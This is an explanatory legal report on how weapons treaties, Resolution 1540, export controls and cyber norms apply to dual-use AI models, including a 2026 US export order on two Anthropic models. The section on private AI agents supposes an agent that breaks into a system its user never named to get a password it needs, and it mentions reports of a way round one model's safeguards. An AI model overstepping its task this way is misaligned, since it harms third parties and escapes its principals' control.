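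The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) defines a precursor as a chemical reactant, so model weights, which are not chemicals, cannot be precursors. Equipment counts as a weapon only if it is specifically designed for use directly in connection with chemical munitions or devices. Software for releasing a chemical fits that description better than software for planning how to make it. But the CWC also forbids "any military preparations" to use chemical weapons, and this ban applies even if the model itself is not a weapon. An army that used a model to plan a chemical attack would probably breach it before acquiring any chemicals.

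The CWC forbids states to assist "anyone", in any way, to do what the treaty prohibits, so the ban covers help to terrorists and lone criminals. Article VII requires each state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do. The state must enact criminal penalties and apply the law to its own nationals abroad. It must therefore make it a crime for a company to help a foreign criminal develop a chemical weapon. Article IV of the BWC does not mention assistance.

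| Question | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Which substances are weapons? | Agents and toxins of types and in quantities without a peaceful justification | Toxic chemicals and precursors, unless the holder's purpose, the type and the quantity are permitted |
| Which equipment? | Equipment designed to use the agents | Equipment specifically designed for using chemical munitions |
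| Whom must a state not help? | States, groups of states and international organisations | Anyone |
| What must it do about private actors? | Prohibit and prevent weapons in places it governs | Criminalise every forbidden activity, including assistance |
| What protects peaceful trade? | Article X | Article XI |
| Who supports the treaty? | A UN unit of four people | An organisation with its own inspectors |

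Both treaties cover toxins, the poisons that living things produce, such as ricin from castor beans. If someone used a model to design a new toxin as a weapon, a state that belongs to both treaties would also have to meet the CWC's wider duty on assistance.

### What the OPCW has done about AI

Scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the CWC, first discussed AI applications at a workshop in 2017. In July 2024 the OPCW's director-general announced a temporary working group on AI, and its 15 experts from 14 countries met during 2025. The European Union and the United States funded the group's work and China hosted a meeting in Shanghai, a degree of cooperation that the REAIM summits no longer attract.

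The group's report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concludes that AI is already speeding up chemists' search for new compounds and ways to make them. The same tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design a toxic chemical. The group was also concerned about automated laboratories that customers operate remotely. If machines take over work that once required skilled people, the traditional signs of a weapons programme may change.

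Several of the 16 recommendations concern companies. The group recommends that the OPCW keep a list of firms that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, pay special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification, and make the firms aware of the risks. It also recommends that the OPCW work with governments to develop indicators of misuse, and suggests looking for people who acquire toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason and for unusual queries on synthesis platforms. Governments can already watch chemical sales, but usually only the companies see the queries. The indicators will therefore work only if the companies look for them and report what they find, which the OPCW cannot compel them to do.

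The general purpose criterion also permits the OPCW's own plans. The group recommends that OPCW staff explore how AI could predict new ways to make known warfare agents, so that the organisation can prepare for them. The same study would be weapons development if a government ordered it for an attack. The results would need careful guarding even if the study's purpose were protective.

None of the recommendations defines when a model counts as part of a weapon, or when supplying a model counts as assistance. The group's task was mainly technical, so these legal questions are still for the parties to decide.

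### Must states already put safeguards on models?

On the narrow reading of these treaties, only the intention to make weapons matters. Their negotiators knew that the same equipment and chemicals serve both medicine and war, so they chose to ban hostile purposes and leave the technology free. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention and Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention protect that choice. National laws support this reading, since they mostly punish people who act knowingly. On this reading, a government that outlaws biological and chemical weapons and prosecutes offenders has done its duty, and an AI company that wants nobody to make a weapon has done nothing wrong.

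The broad reading starts from the duty to prevent. A weapon's purpose determines whether it is illegal, but a state has to act before anyone forms that purpose, for example by requiring locks on laboratory freezers. On this reading, the "necessary measures" of Article IV include controls on any AI model that can seriously help someone make a weapon. The duty would grow with the technology, because what is necessary depends on the risk. Supporters can also argue that publishing a model's weights is irreversible, because a government cannot retrieve every copy of a file the way it can recall a batch of chemicals.

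Governments seldom state a legal position on how Article IV applies to AI. The best evidence of their views is the Working Group's draft of October 2025, which recommends that states take relevant international instruments into account while developing "necessary measures" to "prohibit and prevent the possible intentional misuse of biology" arising from new technologies. This wording resembles Article IV, which suggests that the drafters had prevention duties in mind and gives the broad reading some support. But they wrote "should", left the measures to national circumstances and mentioned only intentional misuse. Another paragraph would only encourage states to update their laws on dual-use technologies. Jeremias, a German researcher on biological risks, finds very few specific legal norms on AI at any level.

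The two readings are largely compatible, since purpose can determine what counts as a weapon while prevention determines what a state must do beforehand. The disagreement is about whether controls on models are "necessary", which depends on how much help the models give beyond a textbook or search engine. If they add little, Article IV does not require states to license them, just as it does not require states to license chemistry lessons. If they add a lot, a state that does nothing would struggle to claim it had taken every necessary measure. Jeremias questions a well-known claim that chatbots can guide students towards dangerous pathogens, asking whether the students could have found the information without AI. A later section covers the evidence on novices.

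### A state's vaccine-design model

Suppose a government health institute trains a model to design vaccines. To do this well, the model must capture how viruses infect people and evade immunity, so it could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Article I permits the work because its purpose is peaceful. The institute could probably also use the model to predict dangerous variants and prepare for them, since protection is a permitted purpose. If the institute then made those variants, their types and quantities would have to fit that purpose, and clear records of why it ran each experiment would help prove that they did.

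On the narrow reading, the state owes nothing more. But the broad reading fits this case well, because the state controls the model and the institute can protect it at little cost. If the institute left the weights unguarded, and a criminal in the same country stole them and developed a weapon, the state would struggle to show that it had taken every necessary measure.

Suppose a poorer country asks for the model under Article X. The institute would find it hard to justify a flat refusal without a specific concern about that country. It could keep the weights and offer supervised access, so that foreign scientists get vaccine designs while the institute can refuse and record suspicious requests. The country might object that it would then depend on the institute indefinitely, which is the sort of inequality Article X was meant to reduce.

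### The same model in a weapons programme

If the defence ministry orders the institute's staff to design an agent for an attack, the state's conduct becomes unlawful because its purpose has changed, even if the model stays the same. The breach plausibly begins when the staff start to design the agent, since "develop" must cover some work before production. For chemical weapons, the ban on military preparations would strengthen that conclusion.

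Outsiders would find the breach very hard to detect at this stage, and the BWC has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the BWC, and other governments learned much of what they knew about it from defectors. A few researchers with a model would leave far less visible evidence than factories and test sites. A later section covers how states might check compliance.

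Other states could also become responsible. A government would not have assisted the weapons programme if a university in its country had shared the model in good faith. But it would be assisting under Article III if it learned of the programme and one of its state laboratories kept sending updates.

Whether Article I of the BWC covers the model itself matters when the programme ends. Article II required states to destroy the items covered by Article I, or divert them to peaceful purposes, within nine months of the treaty entering into force. If Article I does not cover the model, the state must stop the weapons work but may keep the weights. On Guthrie's wider view of the criterion, the state could keep the model only for peaceful use. It would have to delete a version that the ministry had specially trained for weapons work, because that version would have no obvious peaceful use.

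### A company's open release

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, and a criminal abroad uses the model to help make a biological weapon. The criminal breaks the law of the country where he acts, assuming that country has implemented Article IV. Under the attribution rules in the first section, the release is not an act of the company's home state, so that state is responsible only if it breached its own duties.

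The home state probably has not breached Article III. The published model is not an agent or a weapon, so the state has not allowed a transfer of an Article I item. The wording on assistance does not cover the criminal, because he is not a state. Article IV applies most clearly to the country where he made the weapon. If he lived in the home state, it would have to show that it had taken the necessary measures, and the broad reading would then matter a great deal.

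If the weapon is chemical, by contrast, the CWC requires the home state to make it a crime to assist "anyone", including a foreign criminal. The company would still normally escape conviction if it did not know about the criminal, and a general awareness that some users are dangerous is probably not enough to convict it. The state has met its duty to legislate even if the prosecution fails.

Suppose instead that the company's own tests had shown that the model gave serious help with making weapons, that the company shared the results with its government, and that neither acted before the release. The company still would not have known about the criminal, but the government would have learned of a serious risk while it could still act. Under a test like the one in the Srebrenica judgment, that would be enough to trigger a duty to prevent. The government could reply that the weapon was made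 abroad, outside the territorial limit of Article IV, or that the criminal would have succeeded without the model. It could not make either argument if he worked on its territory and investigators could show that he depended on the model.

This case shows the largest gap in the treaties, which deal well with people who want weapons but much less well with people who carelessly make weapons easier to obtain.

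### AI in the BWC Working Group

The Working Group is the parties' main chance to narrow that gap. Its mandate covers seven subjects, including new science and national laws, and it works by consensus. At its August 2026 session, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), its Brazilian chair, Frederico Meyer, cited recent reports of AI-designed viruses and warned that such capabilities might outpace governments' ability to prevent their misuse.

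The October 2025 draft deals with science mostly through voluntary measures, and its recommendations on science refer to "emerging and converging technologies" without naming AI. They encourage states to scan for new risks, share their views and promote codes of conduct for relevant professionals. In comments published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026), a panellist wanted the codes to include "professionals in artificial intelligence and computational biology", since many AI engineers have no training in biosecurity. Experts from China, Russia, the United States and ten other countries have also met unofficially, and INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) draws on their discussions.

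Governments disagree even about voluntary codes. The draft welcomed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a model code for scientists. In August the United States proposed deleting the sentence about them, Russia opposed the deletion, and China said that "acknowledge" was the weakest verb it could accept. If governments cannot agree on how to mention a voluntary code, they are unlikely to agree soon on duties for AI companies.

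The more promising proposal is a permanent body for scientific advice. Every party could send an expert to a large review group, while a committee of up to 25 specialists would write annual findings. Temporary groups of up to 15 could study a single topic such as AI. IAP, an international network of science academies, tested the idea in Trieste in February 2024, using AI as the trial subject. The 38 experts, from 32 countries, stressed the need for continuous review. The new body could only advise, but it could give the parties a shared view of how much help AI models provide, and the meaning of "necessary measures" largely depends on that. It would need to work faster than the OPCW's group, which reported 20 months after the director-general announced it, because AI models change a great deal in that time.

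By the end of the August session, delegates had at least provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the draft, but none of it binds anyone until they agree on the whole. The remaining disputes include transfer restrictions, the role of consensus in the new bodies, and verification, for which the United States has proposed using AI. Iran and Russia have objected most often, though the United States also held out on several points. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists the next session for 7 to 11 December 2026, the last before the group's mandate expires. Any result then goes to the review conference in 2027.

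That conference could settle part of the legal argument. If the parties declared that controls on dangerous models are among the "necessary measures" of Article IV, interpreters would have to take this into account. The October 2025 wording is too soft to have that effect. According to CBW Events, some delegates have begun to wonder whether another forum might be better. Guthrie thinks the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons in war, would be an obvious choice. The Protocol contains no duty to prevent private people from developing these weapons, so what governments must do about AI developers would still have to be settled under the BWC.

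## What must states do to stop others misusing dual-use AI?

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to outlaw private work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to control the materials and technology that could help someone make them. It binds even states that never joined the weapons treaties, but it probably does not yet cover AI model weights. Export controls can cover weights, but each government decides whether its own do. The resolution does not deal with cyberattacks, for which states have agreed mainly on voluntary norms.

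### Three duties under Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* followed the discovery that the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had sold nuclear technology through a private smuggling network. Most weapons treaties deal with governments, but Resolution 1540 deals with "non-State actors", which it defines as individuals or entities not acting under the lawful authority of a state. This definition covers AI companies as well as terrorists and smugglers.

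Under paragraph 1, states must not give "any form of support" to non-state actors that attempt to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A government that gave a terrorist group access to a model for this purpose would breach the paragraph. The Biological Weapons Convention's rule on assistance does not cover help to terrorists. Neither rule specifies what the government must know about the recipient, but "support" in paragraph 1 plausibly means help to a recipient whose aims the state knows or has good reason to suspect.

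Paragraph 2 requires states to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against private work on these weapons, including attempts and assisting or financing the work. States do this "in accordance with their national procedures", so each one words its own offences. It should be a crime in every country for an engineer to knowingly help a customer use a model to plan the production of a nerve agent, but a developer that knew nothing of the plan would normally not be committing an offence.

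Paragraph 3 is about prevention. States must establish domestic controls to stop the weapons from spreading, including controls over "related materials". It lists four kinds of measure, which are much easier to apply to a vial than to a file:

| Measure | For a dangerous pathogen | For model weights, if the duty covers them |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting and security | An inventory of samples | A record of every copy and of who can open it |
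| Physical protection | Locked laboratories and freezers | Guarded data centres |
| Border controls and law enforcement | Customs checks on parcels | Investigation of theft and smuggling; customs officers have little to inspect |
| Export controls | A licence to ship samples abroad | A licence to send the file abroad |

The resolution also covers "means of delivery", but only missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed" to deliver these weapons. Software that steers an ordinary farm drone falls outside that definition, even if a terrorist could use the drone to spray a toxin. Paragraph 2 would still require the state to outlaw the toxin attack itself.

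### Are model weights "related materials"?

Related materials are materials, equipment and technology that "could be used" to design, develop, produce or use the weapons. They count only if "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" cover them or they appear on national control lists.

A model that gives real help with designing a pathogen easily meets the usefulness test, because it "could be used" for a weapon whatever its developer intended. It is less certain that model weights are "technology", which export lawyers usually understand as the information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. But the Council did not adopt that technical definition, and the ordinary meaning of the word is broad enough to include software.

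The listing test is the main obstacle. The biological and chemical weapons treaties do not clearly cover models, as the previous section explained, and the main international control lists appear to have no entry for AI model weights. The US list briefly had one. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of some advanced models under export control, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule.

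Even if that entry had survived, it would probably not have bound other countries. According to the UN's *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, the committee that oversees the resolution does not endorse or require any control list, and each state may adopt the lists it considers appropriate. The definition of "related materials" refers to "national control lists" without specifying whose, so a literal reader could argue that an American entry makes model weights "related materials" everywhere, but that reading would let the strictest government set the rules for all the others.

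A more ambitious argument is based on what the weights contain. Control lists already cover technical information for producing certain pathogens and chemicals. If a model can reproduce that information on request, sending its weights abroad resembles sending an encrypted copy of the instructions. The comparison works well for a version that a laboratory has trained on secret production data, but badly for a model that learned from published papers, because export controls generally exempt public information. No court or agency appears to have ruled on the harder case of a model that combines public facts into an unpublished method.

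Supporters of a wider duty can also point out that paragraph 3 requires effective controls to prevent proliferation, "including" controls over related materials, so those controls may be only one part of the duty. On this reading, a government that knew a particular model gave serious help with biological weapons could not excuse itself by saying that no list mentioned model weights. But three of the four measures in the paragraph apply to "such items", which suggests that the Council mainly had the listed materials in mind.

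Resolution 1540 is best read today as requiring no specific controls on model weights unless a state has listed them or they contain information that a list already covers. If it covered all capable models, strict application would end their open release, because a state must "account for" related materials and nobody can account for the copies of a file that anyone may download. But the resolution requires only "appropriate" measures, so a government could decide that a weak model needs none.

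### What the Council has said since 2004

The Council has adopted five follow-up resolutions. Resolution 1977 of 2011 came closest to addressing software. Its preamble stressed the need to control intangible transfers of technology (by email, download or conversation) and access to information useful for weapons of mass destruction. A preamble creates no duty, but this one is evidence that the Council thought the relevant technology could cross a border without being physically shipped.

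The latest renewal, Resolution 2663 of 2022, extended the committee's mandate to November 2032 and required a full review of implementation by December 2027. It covered scientific advances in general rather than AI specifically. According to a UN (2022) meeting summary, India welcomed the new mandate's attention to emerging technologies, while China wanted the committee to protect developing countries' right to use technology peacefully.

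Governments have since raised AI directly in the Council. The UAE Mission to the UN warned it that non-state actors could misuse AI to acquire or develop weapons of mass destruction. In a March 2026 speech, *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, the British diplomat Jennifer MacNaughtan said that the spread of advanced technologies had made the threat "more acute, not less". She did not propose listing AI models.

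Most of the detailed work happens outside the Council. UNODA's *1540 TechHorizon Launched* (2025) describes a project that brings British academics and officials together to study AI and the resolution. Participants at the project's June 2026 symposium discussed AI, intangible transfers and services that rent out capabilities online, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026). UNODA also wants funding for an AI tool that would help customs and licensing officials recognise controlled items.

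The 2027 review could recommend that states consider adding the riskiest model weights to their lists. A binding decision is less likely, because the committee consists of the Council's fifteen members, and in 2025 they could not agree even on a work programme after six drafts. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) explains that Russia wants the committee's experts to act under the committee's strict direction, while the United States wants less oversight of them. A UN summary of a Council debate in August 2025 also notes differences over export controls and peaceful use. Guidance may be easier to agree on, since the committee has already published a voluntary technical guide on export controls and could add a chapter on software.

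### How voluntary lists become binding law

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends a listed item abroad. Two informal groups of governments write the lists that matter most here. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and related dual-use technology. It dates from 1996 and has 42 member states. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological items. It began in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly with imported ingredients. It has 42 member states plus the European Union. Russia belongs to Wassenaar but not to the Australia Group, and China belongs to neither.

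Neither group is based on a treaty. The members of each group agree on entries by consensus, and each member then puts them into its own law and decides on individual licences. For example, when the Australia Group adds a piece of laboratory equipment, the EU copies the entry into the annex of its dual-use regulation. The regulation, rather than the group's decision, then requires a German manufacturer to get a licence to sell that equipment to a buyer outside the EU.

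States outside the groups can copy the groups' lists or write their own. Resolution 1540 requires every state to have "appropriate effective" export controls, but only "calls upon" states to develop control lists "when necessary". The OSCE, Europe's main regional security organisation, says in its *Best Practice Guide on UN Security Council Resolution (UNSCR) 1540 Export Controls* that no single model suits every country. A WTO guide also notes that the resolution prescribes no specific trade measures.

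Export control groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement are slow because they decide by consensus. Russia can block any new Wassenaar entry, and since 2024 the United States and several allies have introduced matching national controls on items such as quantum computers without a Wassenaar entry. Governments could control AI models the same way, but this would not restrain developers in countries that did not take part.

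The lists already include some software. In 2021 the Australia Group added software for DNA-making machines that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. In 2013 Wassenaar added software for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software", which secretly takes over computers. Security researchers complained that the wording would hinder their defensive work, and members later exempted reporting flaws and responding to attacks. A general-purpose model doesn't fit either entry easily. It can write intrusion software but is not specially designed for that, and a list covering everything that can write such code would also cover many ordinary programming tools.

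Many countries therefore have catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted items. Under EU law, an exporter needs a licence for any item if the authorities tell it that the item may be intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. US law gives the authorities a similar power. These controls suit AI models better than lists do because they depend on the customer and the likely use, but they work only when the exporter or the government has some idea who the customer is.

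Export law now also covers transfers that involve no physical shipment. In the EU, emailing software to people outside the bloc or making it available to them online is an export. In the United States, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office can be a "deemed export". These transfers don't pass through customs, so officials depend on companies' own records. According to UNODA, officials at a Japanese-Philippine forum on export controls in March 2026 stressed that licensing procedures and lists are no longer enough to measure whether an export control system works.

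### The exemption for what is already public

Control lists generally exempt software and technology "in the public domain", which here means available without restrictions on sharing it further. An item can qualify even if it is under ordinary copyright. The General Software Note in the EU's list, reproduced by EU Monitor, applies the exemption to software, and American law similarly leaves most "published" software uncontrolled.

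An open release would therefore normally escape control even if model weights were on a list. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations only if their developers kept the weights closed. Under such a rule, a company may need a licence to send its weights to one foreign laboratory under a strict contract, but it needs none to post them for everyone.

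There are good reasons for the exemption. A licence cannot keep a foreign government from reading what is already on the internet, and scientists could hardly publish if every paper needed official approval. In the United States, requiring a licence to publish would also raise constitutional questions about free speech. These reasons are strongest for information that has been public for a while and weaker just before a model's release, when the weights are still secret and a control could still work.

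The Netherlands tested this distinction in 2012. The virologist Ron Fouchier had made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, and he wanted to publish how he did it. The Dutch government insisted he needed an export licence because his results were not yet public. He applied under protest and received one. A court upheld the government's position in 2013, but an appeal court later set the ruling aside on procedural grounds, so the legal question remained open. A government could make the same argument about a developer that is about to post the weights of a dangerous model.

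States could also change the exemption. The General Software Note in the EU list offers a precedent. It exempts software that anyone can buy in a shop, but that part of the exemption does not cover information-security software. A similar exception for AI might apply only to models that had shown serious weapons-related abilities in tests. It would have to take effect before a model was released, and it would restrain only developers in countries that adopted it. A broader exception would conflict with the right to peaceful exchange under the biological weapons treaty, because most users of an open model have harmless purposes.

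### The American order of June 2026

The United States has gone further than the lists. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

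US officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards and feared it would let users find and exploit software flaws with the model. According to Reuters' account of the letter in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

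The US Commerce Department acted through a private notice known as an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. This letter was new in covering every foreign person in the world. The American law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two further departures from earlier practice. Commerce treated a model itself, not just its weights or source code, as a controlled item. It also treated remote access to the model as an export, though it had taken the opposite view of cloud software in published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014.

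| Way of sharing a model | Usual American practice | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sending weights abroad | Licence only if a list or catch-all rule applies | Licence |
| Posting weights publicly | Generally no control | Not at issue, since both models were closed |
| Remote use by foreigners | Not an export | Licence |
| Access by foreign employees in the United States | Licence only for controlled technology | Licence |

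Remote use and possession of the weights differ in security terms, because a developer that keeps the weights can still refuse requests and close accounts. Commerce's older practice made sense for ordinary software but left a gap for AI, because a remote user can obtain working attack code without receiving the program that wrote it. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, the outputs in question also did not exist yet, and Commerce itself has said that merely potential access is not a release. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

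On 26 June the government relaxed the order, letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity.

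The order shows that a government can act alone when its law already gives it broad export powers and the developer is on its territory. It did not depend on Resolution 1540, which covers neither hacking nor transfers to another state's intelligence service. Broad export powers may involve little procedure. In July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

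### Unequal access

Critics objected that one government had decided who in the world could use a leading AI system. Fortune (2026) reported that European officials saw the order as a "kill switch" and renewed their calls for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that their own countries control. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban applied to cyber defenders in partner countries, who lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. A commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that the order branded allies as adversaries and undermined the administration's own plan to export American AI.

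The reply is that the order was a clumsy safety measure, not an attempt to cut off Europe. An analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that the order singled out foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. In practice, the models were unavailable in the United States as well as in France and Japan.

This reply is convincing for the first two weeks but weaker for the four days after 26 June, when approved American operators of critical infrastructure could use Mythos 5 and defenders of similar systems abroad could not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported safety tests but objected to this kind of selection, writing, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). A government could justify a short list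 of trusted defenders because someone has to go first while engineers repair a safeguard, but that would not explain why nationality or location should decide who is on it.

Allies could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on shared tests and a shared list of trusted defenders. Poorer states outside such an arrangement could still object, as China did in the Council in 2022, that security rules can limit their right to use technology peacefully.

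### Voluntary norms for cyberspace

The UN's main texts on hacking are voluntary. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed on eleven norms of responsible state behaviour, and the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them. Under these norms, states should not attack critical infrastructure in peacetime or target another country's computer emergency response teams. They should help other states whose critical infrastructure is attacked, encourage people to report software flaws responsibly, and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools.

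The norm most relevant to private misuse is that states should not "knowingly" allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts in cyberspace. In 2021, a second group of experts explained that when a state learns of such activity, or another state notifies it in good faith, it should take reasonable and feasible steps to investigate and deal with it. The experts did not expect governments to monitor everything that happens on their networks.

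The norm's wording leaves a gap, because normally only a state, or someone whose conduct counts as a state's, can commit an internationally wrongful act. Read strictly, the norm would cover a foreign intelligence service that uses rented servers in a third country, but not an ordinary criminal who does the same. The gap is partly filled by the norm on helping other states, under which governments should respond to requests to curb malicious activity from their territory aimed at critical infrastructure, whoever is behind it.

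States disagree about whether international law obliges them to stop others misusing dual-use AI. The International Court of Justice held in its *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, among others, apply that duty to cyberspace. The United Kingdom and Israel have doubted that state practice supports a specific rule of due diligence there. The UN cybercrime convention of 2024 will provide part of the answer. It requires parties to make unauthorised access to computers a crime, and it takes effect after forty states have ratified it.

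### When private users run AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. Suppose a criminal in one country rents a server in a second, uses it to run an agent built on an openly released model from a third, and tells the agent to break into hospital computers in a fourth.

The country with the server can act fastest. Once the victim state notifies that country, it should have the hosting company shut the agent down and preserve the evidence. The criminal's country should investigate him and cooperate in prosecuting him. The developer's country has much less to do, because the attack neither starts from its territory nor passes through it. The norm against spreading malicious tools hardly applies to a general-purpose model, though it would apply to a version trained and sold for breaking into computers.

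The developer's country would have more responsibility if the criminal used the model through the developer's own servers. The attack would then run partly on that country's territory, and the developer might be able to stop it by closing one account. Hosted models are therefore easier to bring under the existing norms than open ones, even if they are equally capable.

What a state is expected to do depends largely on what its government knows. A company may see suspicious traffic days before any official does, but its knowledge does not automatically count as the state's. Anthropic has promised to report malicious activity, and once the US government receives such reports, it can no longer say it was unaware. Other governments could get the same information by requiring reports from their own developers and hosting companies. Some may prefer not to, because a state that does not know about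 misuse is expected to do less under the norm.

The norms also assume there is time to send a notice. An agent may copy itself to a new server or finish its work in the hours one foreign ministry takes to write to another. Since 2024 the UN has run a directory of contact points that governments can use to reach one another about cyber incidents, but it sets no deadline for replies.

An agent may also attack a system its user never mentioned, for example to get a password it needs for its task. If the law requires intent, the user may have committed no crime. The state's role changes less, because under the norms it should deal with harmful activity it knows about, and that activity is equally harmful whether or not a person planned it. Applying the norms to such cases would still require some agreement, since the experts who wrote them were thinking of human attackers.

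### The permanent forum

In July 2025 a UN working group open to all states agreed by consensus to set up the Global Mechanism, a permanent forum where governments can discuss these questions. It replaces a series of temporary groups and covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for states with less capacity. It holds yearly plenary meetings, has smaller groups for particular topics, and decides by consensus. Egriselda López of El Salvador chairs it.

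The mechanism can develop the existing norms and consider whether states need new binding rules. Russia has long wanted a treaty. According to PressAfrik, it proposed a draft resolution at the First Committee in October 2026 that favoured a binding treaty based on national sovereignty. France called Russia's conduct incompatible with the principles it promotes at the UN, and Ukraine accused it of trying to control the mechanism from outside. Russia replied that its text was neutral in substance and faithful to earlier UN work.

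The mechanism is therefore unlikely to produce a treaty soon, because Russia's opponents can block one there. Russia can also block stronger norms. States could more easily use the mechanism to agree on guidance about AI agents, such as how quickly a state should act on a notice or what evidence a hosting company should preserve. They could do this without settling whether the norms are already law.

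## Which rules reach AI companies and their civilian models?

The security treaties place duties on states, so they reach companies only through national law, contracts and the criminal liability of the people who work for them. Rules on civilian AI apply to companies more directly. The strictest, the European Union's AI Act, requires developers of the most capable models to assess whether those models could help someone carry out a biological or chemical attack. But the civilian rules exclude defence, and when an army adopts a civilian model, the model's developer has few legal duties for what it does in war.

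### How a treaty reaches a company

International security rules reach AI companies most directly through national criminal law. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons and Resolution 1540 require states to outlaw private work on these weapons. Countries differ on whether they prosecute companies themselves. An American prosecutor can charge a company with crimes that employees commit for its benefit. German criminal law punishes only individuals, though the authorities can fine their company.

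Licensing lets a government act before anyone commits a crime. A firm may need permission to sell arms, export a listed item or handle dangerous pathogens, and it can lose that permission if it breaks the conditions. Neither the EU nor the United States requires a general licence to train or release an AI model, although the American export order of June 2026 had much the same effect on two models.

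An army can use a procurement contract to control parts of a vendor's work, for example by requiring the vendor to disclose error rates, describe the training data, keep logs and announce every change to the model. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state to review new weapons but gives it no power over the vendor. The audit trails and incident reports in the A Coruña declaration would probably apply to developers only through such contracts. A vendor that breaks these terms owes damages to the army, but civilians harmed by a faulty system usually cannot enforce the contract.

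Some governments want national regulation, not just contracts, to make the private sector comply with international law. Bruun and colleagues list this among eleven priorities that states gave the UN Secretary-General for future talks on military AI.

### When a supplier becomes an accomplice

An employee of an AI company could commit a war crime by helping an army commit one. Courts have convicted suppliers before. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg convicted Bruno Tesch and his deputy of supplying poison gas to concentration camps while knowing that the SS used it to murder prisoners. The court acquitted their firm's technician, who had no say over the sales.

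In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq an ingredient of mustard gas, which Iraqi forces used against Iranians and Kurds. The court acquitted him of complicity in genocide for lack of proof that he knew of any genocidal intent.

An engineer who keeps a targeting system running after learning that officers use it to deliberately attack civilians would be in a position like van Anraat's. An engineer who knows only that the system makes mistakes probably would not be, because complicity requires an underlying crime. If the Minab strike was a mistake, as US officials say, nobody at Palantir or Anthropic was complicit in a war crime there.

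The International Criminal Court has a stricter test for liability. Its statute requires an accomplice of this kind to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and a supplier interested only in the money could deny having that purpose. The court can try only individuals, not companies.

### What the UN expects of business

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, 31 voluntary principles that the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address companies themselves. A company should avoid causing or contributing to human rights abuses, and should try to prevent abuses that its customers commit with its products. In armed conflicts it should also respect IHL. To do this, the company should carry out "human rights due diligence", which means looking for such risks, acting on what it finds and reporting on the results. Unlike a state's duty of due diligence, this is not a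 legal obligation under the principles.

A developer whose model ranks targets would therefore have to ask how often the rankings are wrong and how carefully the army's officers check them. If the rankings are often wrong or poorly checked, the developer should use whatever leverage it has over the army, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. But the army may classify the information the developer needs, and a company with one large military customer has little leverage.

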